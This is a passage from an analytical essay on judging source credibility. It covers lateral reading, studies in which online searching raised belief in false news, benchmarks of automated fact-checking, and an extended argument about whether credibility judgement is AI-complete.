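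The fact-checkers did what Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. They skimmed the page, left it, and looked it up on other websites in new tabs. Historians and students tended to read "vertically", staying on the page and studying it closely. The fact-checkers also showed what the researchers call click restraint, looking over the search results before choosing one instead of clicking on the first. In another task, they quickly found out who had paid for a California lawsuit, according to The Stanford Daily's *Fact checkers best historians, Stanford students at judging source credibility*.

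Stanford News (2017) reports that some historians and students left the page to read laterally but searched badly, for example by not putting quotation marks around an exact phrase. The study compared small groups of people with very different jobs, so it can't show how much anyone would gain from learning to read laterally.

Lateral reading often means working out a source weight on the spot, by using other websites to find out who is behind a page. This would not have helped with Wakefield's paper, because those websites would have confirmed that The Lancet was an excellent journal. A reader had to search for the paper's claim instead of the journal.

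### When searching makes people more credulous

People who advise looking a claim up assume that the search will turn up better information. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested this assumption in five experiments with Americans. Participants judged whether popular recent news articles were true, and the researchers asked some participants to search online first. Six professional fact-checkers rated each article at about the same time, and the researchers treated their most common verdict as the correct answer.

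Searching made people more likely to believe false stories in all five experiments. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often participants rated a story as true:

| Experiment | False stories | True stories |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Searchers compared with non-searchers | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. The same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| 3. As in 2, but three to six months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
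| 4. As in 2, with stories about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| 5. As in 1, with a record of the searches | +10.7 | +15.0 |

The changes for true stories in experiments 2 and 4 are small enough to be due to chance. In the first experiment, about 36% of the ratings called a false story true instead of about 30%, an increase of 5.7 points. In the second, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called a story false changed their minds after searching and called it true. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed a story changed to calling it false.

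Searching also raised belief in true stories. In experiments 1 and 5, belief in true stories rose slightly more than belief in false ones. In the other three, where people had already made a first judgement, belief in false stories rose more. Searching seems to have made people more likely to believe whatever they were reading, without making them consistently better at telling true stories from false ones.

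Aslett and colleagues suspect that the cause is data voids, topics where a search finds little except unreliable pages. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded participants' Google results, and the researchers counted a site as unreliable if NewsGuard scored it below 60. Of the people who searched about a false story, 38% saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one. Belief in false stories rose among people who saw poor results, but not among those who saw only very reliable news. This comparison doesn't prove that poor results raised belief, because people who get them may differ in other ways.

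The wording of a search greatly affected whether it returned an unreliable site. When people pasted in a false story's headline or web address, 77% of their searches did, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article claimed that lockdowns and vaccine mandates were causing an "engineered famine". No searches that included "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, but 63% of searches for "engineered famine" did. Reliable outlets don't use that phrase, so searching for it leads back to the people who invented it.

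Searching can help as well as backfire. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after an internet search, and the average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The outcome probably depends on what reliable material exists and whether people find it. The fact-checkers whom Wineburg and McGrew watched knew how to search and which results to ignore. Choosing which results to ignore is itself a form of source weighting, so people who check a claim by searching still have to judge the sources they find.

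### How automated systems check claims

A full automated check has five steps:

1. A language model splits the text into separate claims. "Wakefield's 1998 study of 12 children proved that the MMR vaccine causes autism" contains a true claim about the date, a true one about the number of children, and a false one about what the study proved.
2. The system writes search queries for each claim and collects documents.
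3. It traces what the documents say to its origin, so that ten articles about one study count as one piece of evidence.
4. It compares the evidence with the claim.
5. It gives a verdict, such as "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough evidence", along with its reasons.

Most tests start from a single claim and score the evidence and the verdict, so they reveal little about the splitting or the tracing. One widely used test is AVeriTeC, which *ClaimCheck* (2025) describes as 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organizations, with about 1,000 archived web articles for each claim. *ClaimCheck* reports that GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 53.2% of claims from memory alone, while a system that combined it with the archived articles scored 72.4%.

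A competition in 2025 used a stricter measure, in which a correct verdict counted only if the system had also found good enough evidence for it (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025). The winning team's paper, *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), reports that its system scored 0.33 on 1,000 new claims, which means it gave the right verdict with adequate evidence about a third of the time. The next four entries scored between 0.20 and 0.27. The rules allowed only openly available models and less than a minute per claim, so the best systems without those limits could probably do better.

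In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested the winner, the runner-up and seven simpler or older models on four sets of claims. The models were 14 to 22 percentage points more accurate when given evidence chosen by human annotators instead of using what their own searches found. On a measure that counts each type of verdict equally, the runner-up did best on biomedical claims, scoring 0.70, but scored only 0.31 on climate claims from social media.

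On those climate claims, the most accurate model, at 61.8%, read only the claim and no evidence. Poor search results had misled the others. Usmanova and colleagues also suspect that the wording of the claims reveals the answer. If so, the model has learned what false claims tend to sound like, much as a quality filter learns what good writing sounds like, and its accuracy is little evidence that it can check claims.

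### Errors after the evidence is found

Better searching would not fix every fact-checking error. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) followed the evidence for 293 claims through every stage of a system built on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. The claims came from AVeriTeC and two Wikipedia-based sets, FEVER and FEVER 2.0, the second of which people wrote to be difficult. The system first searched small collections that held only evidence chosen by human annotators, then the full collections, which contained all of Wikipedia or the archived web pages for each AVeriTeC claim.

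| Percentage of correct verdicts | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small collections, one search | 81.0 | 74.2 | 65.0 |
| Full collections, one search | 62.0 | 57.0 | 36.0 |
| Full collections, model chooses its own searches | 66.0 | 51.6 | 42.0 |

One search of the small collections retrieved all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got many of these claims wrong. In 34 cases it answered "not enough information" when the right verdict was "supported" or "refuted", even though it had the complete evidence in 33 of them.

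In 15 of the 33, the model itself declined to decide. Four of these claims had started on satirical or fabricated news sites, and the evidence said so. The annotators had marked the claims as refuted, but the model objected that the evidence didn't discuss the events themselves. Google's AI Overviews had mistaken satire for fact, while this model failed to treat a satirical origin as a reason for disbelief. (Claude proposed these finer categories, and nobody has validated them independently.)

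In the other 18, the model did reach a verdict, but a program that checked its replies for consistency overrode it. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. The model found a sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions and reasoned that the claim was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The program found no passage that supported the claim and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

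Another rule required extra checks on claims that report what someone said. It overruled ten verdicts, seven of which had been correct. The program applied the rule to the claim "35% of revenue goes to states" because it mistook "states" for a verb.

On the 65 Wikipedia claims that annotators had marked as lacking enough evidence, the system was right 49 times with the small collections but only 14 times with all of Wikipedia. Nearly all its errors were definite verdicts. Abstaining had been easy for 39 of these claims because the small collections held nothing on the subject. With plenty of related text to read, the model seems to have treated that text as proof, although a few of its verdicts may rest on evidence that the annotators missed.

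On AVeriTeC, the system scored 36%, far below the 66% it would have scored by answering "refuted" every time. Part of the shortfall was unavoidable, because for 60 of the 99 claims the archive was missing at least one page that the annotators had cited.

More searching did not clearly help. When the model chose its own searches, it made 8 to 11 calls per claim instead of about one. Its results were better on two sets and worse on the third, but none of these differences was large enough to rule out chance. Even repeating the single-search run on the full collections changed 32 of 293 verdicts, although the model received the same evidence in all but one case.

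These results come from one small model and from claims the researchers had already used while developing the system, so they don't show how often a leading model would fail. But ten models with up to 122 billion parameters, given identical evidence, all answered "not enough information" on some claims that had a definite verdict. The number ranged from 17 to 82 out of 215, with the 9-billion-parameter model lowest.

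The simplest version of the system used the claim itself as its only search query. This is safe in a fixed collection of Wikipedia pages. On the open web, a fact-checking system that searches this way could fall into the same data voids as the people who pasted in false headlines.

Finding evidence on both sides can also lead to a wrong verdict. Under one of the program's rules, if some passages support a claim and others refute it, the only acceptable verdict is "conflicting evidence". Suppose the system checked whether the MMR vaccine causes autism and found both Wakefield's paper and the Danish study. If the model marked the first as supporting the claim and the second as refuting it, and correctly concluded that the claim was false, the rule would replace its verdict with "not enough information". To do better, the system would have to recognize that a study of 657,461 children outweighs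 one of 12 and that a retracted paper no longer counts. The need for this kind of understanding is one reason to suspect that judging credibility is AI-complete.

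## Whether judging credibility is AI-complete

A problem is called AI-complete if solving it fully would take general intelligence. The term is modeled on a precise idea from mathematics, but most people who use it have no precise definition in mind. If judging credibility is AI-complete, source weights, labels and fact-checking programs are likely to keep failing in some cases until machines can reason well about almost everything.

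### Where the term comes from

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined "AI-complete" in the 1980s. Erik Mueller's 1987 dissertation called daydreaming another AI-complete problem, because he thought that solving any one problem in AI would solve all the others. Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* quotes the 1991 edition of the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang: "A problem that is AI-complete is, in other words, just too hard." Its examples were human-level vision and language understanding. According to the entry, every attempt at these tasks had failed because of how much background knowledge and "intelligence" they seemed to need, although they may look self-contained.

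Montalvo based the term "AI-complete" on "NP-complete", which has an exact meaning. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Finding a solution may take longer.

Suppose a host wants to seat 60 guests at three large tables so that no two enemies share a table. Checking a plan is quick, because 60 guests form only 1,770 pairs. But there are 3^60 (about 4 × 10^28) possible plans, and nobody knows a method that always finds one that works quickly as the guest list grows.

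*The Metacomplexity Structure of Search Problems* (2026) defines a reduction from one kind of problem to another as a pair of functions. F translates a problem x of the first kind into a problem F(x) of the second, and G translates a solution y of F(x) back into G(x, y), a solution of x. If both translations are quick, a fast method for the second kind of problem gives a fast method for the first. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it. The seating problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

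The translation has to be easier than the problems it translates. Otherwise, the translator could solve the problem itself and pass the answer along. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that nearly any problem would then qualify as "complete", making the term meaningless.

### Attempts at a formal version

Doing the same for AI requires defining the class of problems and the allowed translations. *Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) extends the Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, so that it can also ask a person questions. In different versions of the model, the person answers instantly, takes time, is right only with some probability, or does better when paid. Researchers can then classify problems by how much of the work the human and the machine each do.

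This suits fact-checking rather well, because a program that cuts the human work on a claim from a day to an hour is measurable progress, whether or not the remaining hour requires general intelligence.

Yampolskiy's definition of AI-completeness is closer to that of NP-completeness. He imagines a Human Oracle, a function that can do anything any human mind can, and calls a problem an AI problem if the oracle can solve it. A problem is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and a program can convert every other AI problem into it in polynomial time. A problem is AI-hard if it is at least as difficult as an AI-complete problem, even if no human can solve it.

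His main candidate, in this paper and in a later chapter (Yampolskiy 2013), is the Turing Test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a written conversation. The proof is that anyone can give the machine any problem humans can solve, phrased as a question, and expect the solution as the reply. Answering questions is also AI-complete, because a program that answers any question as well as a human could supply the replies in a Turing Test. Understanding speech is AI-complete too, since text-to-speech software can read the questions aloud. Chess doesn't qualify, because a chessboard can't hold enough information to encode an arbitrary question.

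Yampolskiy's proof that the Turing test is AI-complete works only if passing the test requires the best answer any human could give. A machine can pass for an ordinary person by answering that it doesn't know how to prove a theorem. Yampolskiy also defines an oracle that gives the average human answer, but matching it would show only average ability. A test that demands the best human answer to every question is AI-complete, but that is almost the definition of general intelligence, so the proof adds little.

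Earlier writers had discussed the term without proving that any problem was AI-complete. In *AI-completeness*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Chow (2007) called the term "imprecise but suggestive". McCarthy (2007), one of the founders of AI research, replied that it was worthwhile "even though no-one has proved anything to be AI complete". His candidate was deciding whether any given sentence of first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, is valid. Shipman (2007) objected that this problem looked AI-hard instead. No computer program can decide validity in every case, so the problem would be AI-complete only if humans could do something that no program can.

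A proof about human-level ability needs an exact description of that ability, and nobody has one. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) treats the lack of agreement about what intelligence is as a key problem of the field. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) finds the same gap in an attempted proof that machine learning can't produce human-like AI. The proof needed a rigorous definition of how humans behave in different situations but gave only an informal one.

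Shahaf and Amir's formal work described a machine that consults a person. More recently, *Computing with Stochastic Oracles in AI-Augmented Computation* (Wang, 2026) studies a machine that consults an AI model, whose answers vary at random. In ordinary use, though, "AI-complete" mostly conveys that a problem is very hard, as *AI Complete* notes.

### What people have said about credibility

Few writers seem to have called judging credibility AI-complete. The closest claim comes from Dean Pomerleau and Delip Rao, who founded the Fake News Challenge, a programming contest, after the 2016 American election. Pomerleau had made a casual bet that spam-filtering methods would easily detect fake news. According to The Register's *Roses are red, violets are blue, fake-news-detecting AI is fake news, too* (2017), he and Rao changed their minds after talking to journalists and other researchers. They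 told the site that a program that could label stories true or false would require superintelligence or artificial general intelligence. Rao said it would need "a very subtle understanding and reasoning of the world".

The organizers replaced truth labeling with an easier task called stance detection. Contestants' programs had to decide whether an article's text agreed with a headline, disagreed with it, discussed it without taking a side, or was about something else. The Register's *Humanity needs you... to build an AI bot that can finger rotten* (2017) reproduces the organizers' list of obstacles to truth labeling, most of which are practical rather than a matter of intelligence. There was little labeled data, copyright covered nearly all of it, and the organizers expected people to contest any set of truth labels as biased.

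Others have made weaker claims. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) mentions "the impossible challenge of inferring credibility of individuals and information online", yet it expects ten years of research to produce more accurate systems. The Reuters Institute's *Understanding the Promise and Limits of Automated Fact-Checking* (2018) concluded that much human fact-checking requires judgement and sensitivity to context "far out of reach" of full automation. In *Autonomation, Not Automation* (2022), European fact-checkers said that they neither expected nor wanted AI to take over all their work, and that they often have to evaluate complicated statements and talk to experts.

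These are reports that judging credibility is difficult. None contains an argument that it is as hard as every other intellectual task, so the argument that follows is a reconstruction.

### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Claims can concern any subject.
2. A source's record doesn't settle claims that are new, or that equally good sources dispute.
3. People who want to deceive adapt to any fixed rule.
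4. Whoever rates the sources is also a source, whose credibility someone has to judge.

If all four are true, a good judge of credibility seems to need something a lot like general intelligence, because it would have to reason about any subject, against opponents who are also reasoning, with no higher authority to defer to.

Claims vary widely in subject and in how hard they are to check. Mevan Babakar of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, told The Register that a computer could easily check a claim about population numbers against data. A claim like "the NHS is in crisis" is harder to check because someone has to interpret several datasets and decide what "crisis" means.

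*Grading the Graders* (2026) argues that no single checker could cover everything. Claims about what a computer program will do are undecidable in general, so no method gives the right answer in every case. The truth of claims about the world depends on facts that no formal system contains, and matters of taste have no correct answer. But it also points out that a checker can be complete within a limited domain. For example, a program can reliably check every step of a formal proof.

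Sources' track records also clearly can't settle every claim. Computerworld's *How AI can help solve fake news problem* notes that there isn't an unimpeachable source on every topic, especially for breaking stories, whose facts are still emerging. A track record can still make a new claim more or less probable, but not when the best sources disagree.

The premise about deceivers needs more care. Suppose a developer publishes a rule that weights each source by its estimated reliability, which is (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k correct claims out of n. A deceiver can open a website, copy 98 birth dates from an encyclopaedia, and get a reliability of 0.99. If the site then lies about a drug, the rule adds ln 99, or about 4.60, to the log-odds that the claim is true. If the developer scores each subject separately, the deceiver can copy 98 facts about drugs instead.

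But some signals are much harder to fake. A website can't quickly acquire twenty years of dated articles that other people have archived, and nobody can forge a well-made digital signature without the secret key. So deceivers adapt to any fixed rule only if the gain is worth the effort.

The premise about raters leads to a regress. A developer who relies on NewsGuard's scores has to judge NewsGuard, perhaps by reading what media critics write about it, and then has to judge the critics. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) describes the same infinite regress for programs that verify other programs. But a regress of raters can stop wherever someone can check a claim against the world, for example by observing whether a predicted eclipse happens. In the earlier example of the faulty almanac, checking six answers by hand was enough to identify the copiers.

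Together, the premises show that a judge of credibility needs many different abilities, but showing that it needs all of them would require a reduction.

### The reduction

Any yes-or-no question, such as whether 2^67 − 1 is a prime number, can be turned into a question about which source to believe. Two invented sources, each right in 90 of 100 earlier claims, give opposite answers, and a judge of credibility must choose between them. A judge who always picks the source that is right has also answered the original question.

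In the terms used for NP-completeness, F puts the question into a template about two sources, and G turns "believe the first source" back into "yes". Both steps are trivial, so neither answers the question itself.

The equal records matter because they cancel out. If both sources have reliability r, the Bayesian formula gives

$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}\times\frac{r}{1-r}\times\frac{1-r}{r}=\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}.$$

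Hearing both sources doesn't change the odds, so any reason to favour one answer has to come from what the judge knows or can work out about prime numbers.

The method also works for longer answers, because a series of yes/no questions can spell them out. Five questions are enough to identify a letter of the alphabet, since 2^5 is 32. A perfect judge could therefore give a thousand-letter answer by settling 5,000 disputes, as long as the questions specify one particular answer, such as the alphabetically first correct one.

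This argument proves slightly more than AI-completeness, because a perfect judge would also have to settle questions that no human can, such as whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. In Yampolskiy's terms, that makes perfect judgement AI-hard instead of AI-complete. Shipman made the same correction to McCarthy's candidate. Judgement is AI-complete only if the disputes are limited to questions that some human could answer.

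The reduction also applies only to a perfect judge. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) describes similar reasoning about next-word prediction. A model that correctly continues "The Italian translation of 'The cats saw the dogs.' is:" has translated a sentence, so a good enough predictor should be able to do any task that can be written as text to complete. But the paper notes that a model with high prediction scores won't necessarily do those tasks well.

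If only 2% of the disputes that a credibility judge sees are hard, it can guess on those, get the rest right, and be correct 99% of the time. A 99% accurate judge may therefore do no better than chance on the hard disputes, which are the ones that matter for whether judging credibility is AI-complete.

### Credibility and truth

The most serious objection is that the reduction concerns finding the truth, while credibility is how far a claim deserves belief given what one knows. A judge who knows nothing about prime numbers, and hears two equally reliable sources disagree about whether 2^67 − 1 is prime, can correctly judge the odds to be even without knowing which source is right.

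Such a judge is well calibrated, meaning that the claims it calls 70% probable are true about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration alone can be very easy to achieve. In the reduction, exactly one of the two sources is right each time, so a judge who always answers "50% each" is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in choosing between them.

The prediction loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer) separates useful judges from useless ones. Suppose that a knowledgeable person could settle 60 of 100 disputes with 95% confidence, being right 95% of the time, and that nobody could make any headway with the other 40. The table gives the average loss for three judges:

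| Judge | Well calibrated? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "even odds" | Yes | 0.69 |
| Uses what a knowledgeable person knows | Yes | 0.40 |
| Always knows the truth | Yes | 0 |

The reduction shows how hard it is to always judge correctly what is true. A developer would be very happy with a loss of 0.40, and no reduction shows that reaching it takes general intelligence. Reaching it would still require knowledge, which would have to be very broad to cover many subjects.

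A defender of the argument can reply that most of the difficulty lies in working out what follows from "what one knows." Anyone who can do arithmetic already knows enough, in principle, to determine whether 2^67 − 1 is prime. If the judge answers "even odds" because it hasn't done the calculation, its answer reflects its limits more than the evidence. The objection then depends on how much thinking one expects of a judge. If the judge must take into account everything that follows from the available evidence, the reduction applies again to every mathematical question.

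That standard is far stricter than the one people apply to one another. People don't call a juror credulous for failing to factor a 21-digit number, but they do expect jurors to notice when the evidence favors one side. If two newspapers with equal records disagree about whether a village of 300 people elected its mayor with 40,000 votes, "even odds" is a terrible answer, and seeing why takes a little knowledge of villages and elections. The even-odds objection therefore defeats the reduction at any ordinary standard, but it doesn't refute the premise about the range of subjects.

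The reduction also removes the reasons that real sources give. If the source that denies 2^67 − 1 is prime adds that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287, the judge only has to multiply. Finding those factors is much harder than checking them, so a judge can be less capable than the sources it judges, as long as the honest ones show their evidence.

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* studies an idealized version of this situation, in which a human judge can reliably solve only problems that have a quick method but can consult much stronger AI models during training. It finds that several training methods differ in which harder classes of problems they could reach with such a judge.

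Showing evidence makes a source's credibility easier to judge to the extent that the evidence is easy to check. Few disputes outside mathematics come with evidence that anyone can check by multiplying. Dishonest sources also give reasons, and the layperson Goldman describes often can't tell which expert's reasons are better.

### Counting and children

Part of judging credibility is not AI-complete. Weighting a source by its track record takes only a count of its right and wrong claims, a division, a logarithm and some addition. Truth discovery repeats such calculations in a loop, and a program of a few dozen lines can run it on millions of claims without understanding any of them.

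Young children also use track records. The psychologists Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris studied this in three- and four-year-olds. In experiments of this kind, a child watches two people name familiar objects. One gets the names right, while the other might call a ball a shoe. The two people then give different names to an object the child has never seen, and children tend to prefer the name from the person who was right before.

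This suggests that selective trust doesn't depend on expertise or much education. The child doesn't know the new object's real name, so she must be relying on the source. But children have general intelligence, so their success can't show that the skill is possible without it. The short program is better evidence for that.

The program starts with a record that someone else has compiled, while the child has to compile her own. To do that, she has to know what a ball is, understand that the speaker is trying to name it, and recognize that calling it a "shoe" is a mistake and not a joke. Google's AI Overviews failed at much the same step with the glue recipe. Producing the numbers can therefore take a good deal of understanding, even though the arithmetic done with them is easy.

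In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, several language models identified the better record but then did not use it. Their mistakes are therefore poor evidence that judging credibility requires general intelligence.

Someone who thinks judging credibility is AI-complete might answer that the difficult part is knowing when a record matters. This is plausible, but it is a much narrower claim than the original, because it concerns a particular kind of judgement rather than the ability to answer every question.

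### Useful approximations

Even if perfect judgement were AI-complete, a developer might not need it. Computer scientists routinely deal with NP-complete problems by accepting imperfect solutions.

The host with the three tables can quickly work out a seating plan on paper by placing guests one at a time, always at the table where the newcomer has the fewest enemies. That table holds at most a third of the newcomer's enemies who are already seated, so the full plan separates at least two-thirds of the hostile pairs, however complicated the feuds are.

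Full Fact's *How does Automated Fact Checking work?* argues that an approximate tool can also help human fact-checkers by showing them where to look, even if it handles only a few straightforward sentences and finds trustworthy data for only some of those. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher who had criticized the first version of the Fake News Challenge, approved of stance detection for similar reasons, but warned that the winning program would not solve the problem of fake news.

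Judging credibility differs from NP-complete problems like the wedding seating plan, where the guests' feuds are fixed, because deceivers study whatever method is in use and look for the cases it doesn't cover. A partial solution therefore fails exactly where someone is trying to deceive.

Suppose a filter blocks 99% of false articles. If a deceiver has a language model write 100 versions of the same lie, and each has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With 500 versions it is 99%. The deceiver can then publish the successful version on any number of sites. Testing the filter's accuracy on last year's articles would not reveal this weakness.

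The calculation assumes that the deceiver can make unlimited attempts and see the results. A developer can limit the number of attempts, keep the rule secret or change it often. None of these measures requires general intelligence, and each makes deception harder. Spam filters work this way, and email remains usable even though spammers constantly adapt.

Deception also undermines the argument for AI-completeness, because general intelligence doesn't make people hard to fool. The Register pointed out that many readers fall for the Borowitz Report, a satirical column in the New Yorker, and The Lancet's editors and reviewers accepted Wakefield's paper. How hard a lie is to detect depends on the liar's skill, so no fixed level of intelligence, including human level, protects a judge from every deceiver.

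### What the label still means in 2026

Many tasks once called AI-complete are now routine. Yampolskiy's 2012 list of probable AI-complete problems includes machine translation, speech understanding and working out which sense of a word a writer intends. He classed programming as AI-hard, and wrote that no program could do it outside narrow domains. Language models now do all of these well enough for everyday use. *Understanding Large Language Models* (July 2026) reports that models reached nearly 100% on earlier tests of language understanding much sooner than expected, and performed at gold-medal level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

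Some of this fits a pattern that Chow noticed in 2007. He suggested that the time a task takes people matters a great deal, and contrasted playing go and translating with writing great novels and doing first-rate mathematics, which take years. Go and translation were among the earlier tasks that AI learned to do well. Judging credibility can take seconds or years. A reader can dismiss the glue recipe in seconds, a professional fact-check takes from under an hour to a few days, and it took six years for a journalist to reveal Wakefield's financial interests.

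One could conclude that calling translation AI-complete was a mistake. A task can lose that label when someone finds a method for it. Shipman mentions a problem about solving equations that might have seemed to need ingenuity until two mathematicians published a fast algorithm for it in 1983. Perhaps translation was the same kind of problem and only looked as if it needed general intelligence.

But the way these tasks were solved suggests that the label had some truth in it. Developers trained large networks on huge amounts of text, and the same models could then translate, answer questions and write programs. This fits the suggestion in the Jargon File that the tasks only looked modular. It also fits Chow's definition, under which a problem is AI-complete if the methods for building a solver for it could also build a solver for any other problem requiring intelligence. Unlike the definition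 based on reductions, Chow's doesn't require the solver itself to be reusable.

Harris (2007) said in the same discussion that allowing a very large neural network as a solution seemed "like cheating", but such networks turned out to be the approach that worked.

The Turing Test is a harder case for Yampolskiy's version. *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (2025) cites several studies claiming that language models have passed it, but disputes what they imply. Its own test counts a model as correct only if it predicts the next word of a human-written answer. This standard seems too strict, since another person would often have chosen a different word.

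If the Turing Test is AI-complete, and judging credibility at a human level is an AI problem, then a machine that passes the test should also judge credibility well. The models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested, including GPT-5, were near chance at trusting reliable news sites more than unreliable ones. If those models did pass the Turing Test, the simplest explanation is that passing for an ordinary person doesn't require good judgement of sources. Searching online made the ordinary people in Aslett's study more likely to believe false stories.

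Recent progress also depends on automatic checks, which are often unavailable for credibility judgements. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a step change in solving text-based problems whose answers a program can verify. A program can run code or compare a number with the right answer, and developers can use such checks in training and testing. Nobody has an automatic check for whether a new claim about a politician deserves 60% or 80% belief. Credibility judgement could therefore lag behind mathematics even if it takes no more intelligence.

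In Ashkinaze's test, newer and larger models were better at favouring accurate claims but not at favouring reliable sites, which suggests that judging credibility does not simply rise with general ability. Favouring accurate claims takes knowledge of the subject and looks AI-complete. A short program could favour reliable sites using a list of each site's record.

That comparison covers 13 models and one kind of question. A stronger test would use disputes that were open when the models finished training and have since been settled by events. Researchers could give successive models the same reports and records, ask for probabilities, and compare the prediction losses. If the losses fell as scores on unrelated reasoning tests rose, that would support the idea that judging credibility depends on general intelligence. If the losses stayed flat until developers trained models specifically to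 use records, the main obstacle would be a lack of that training.
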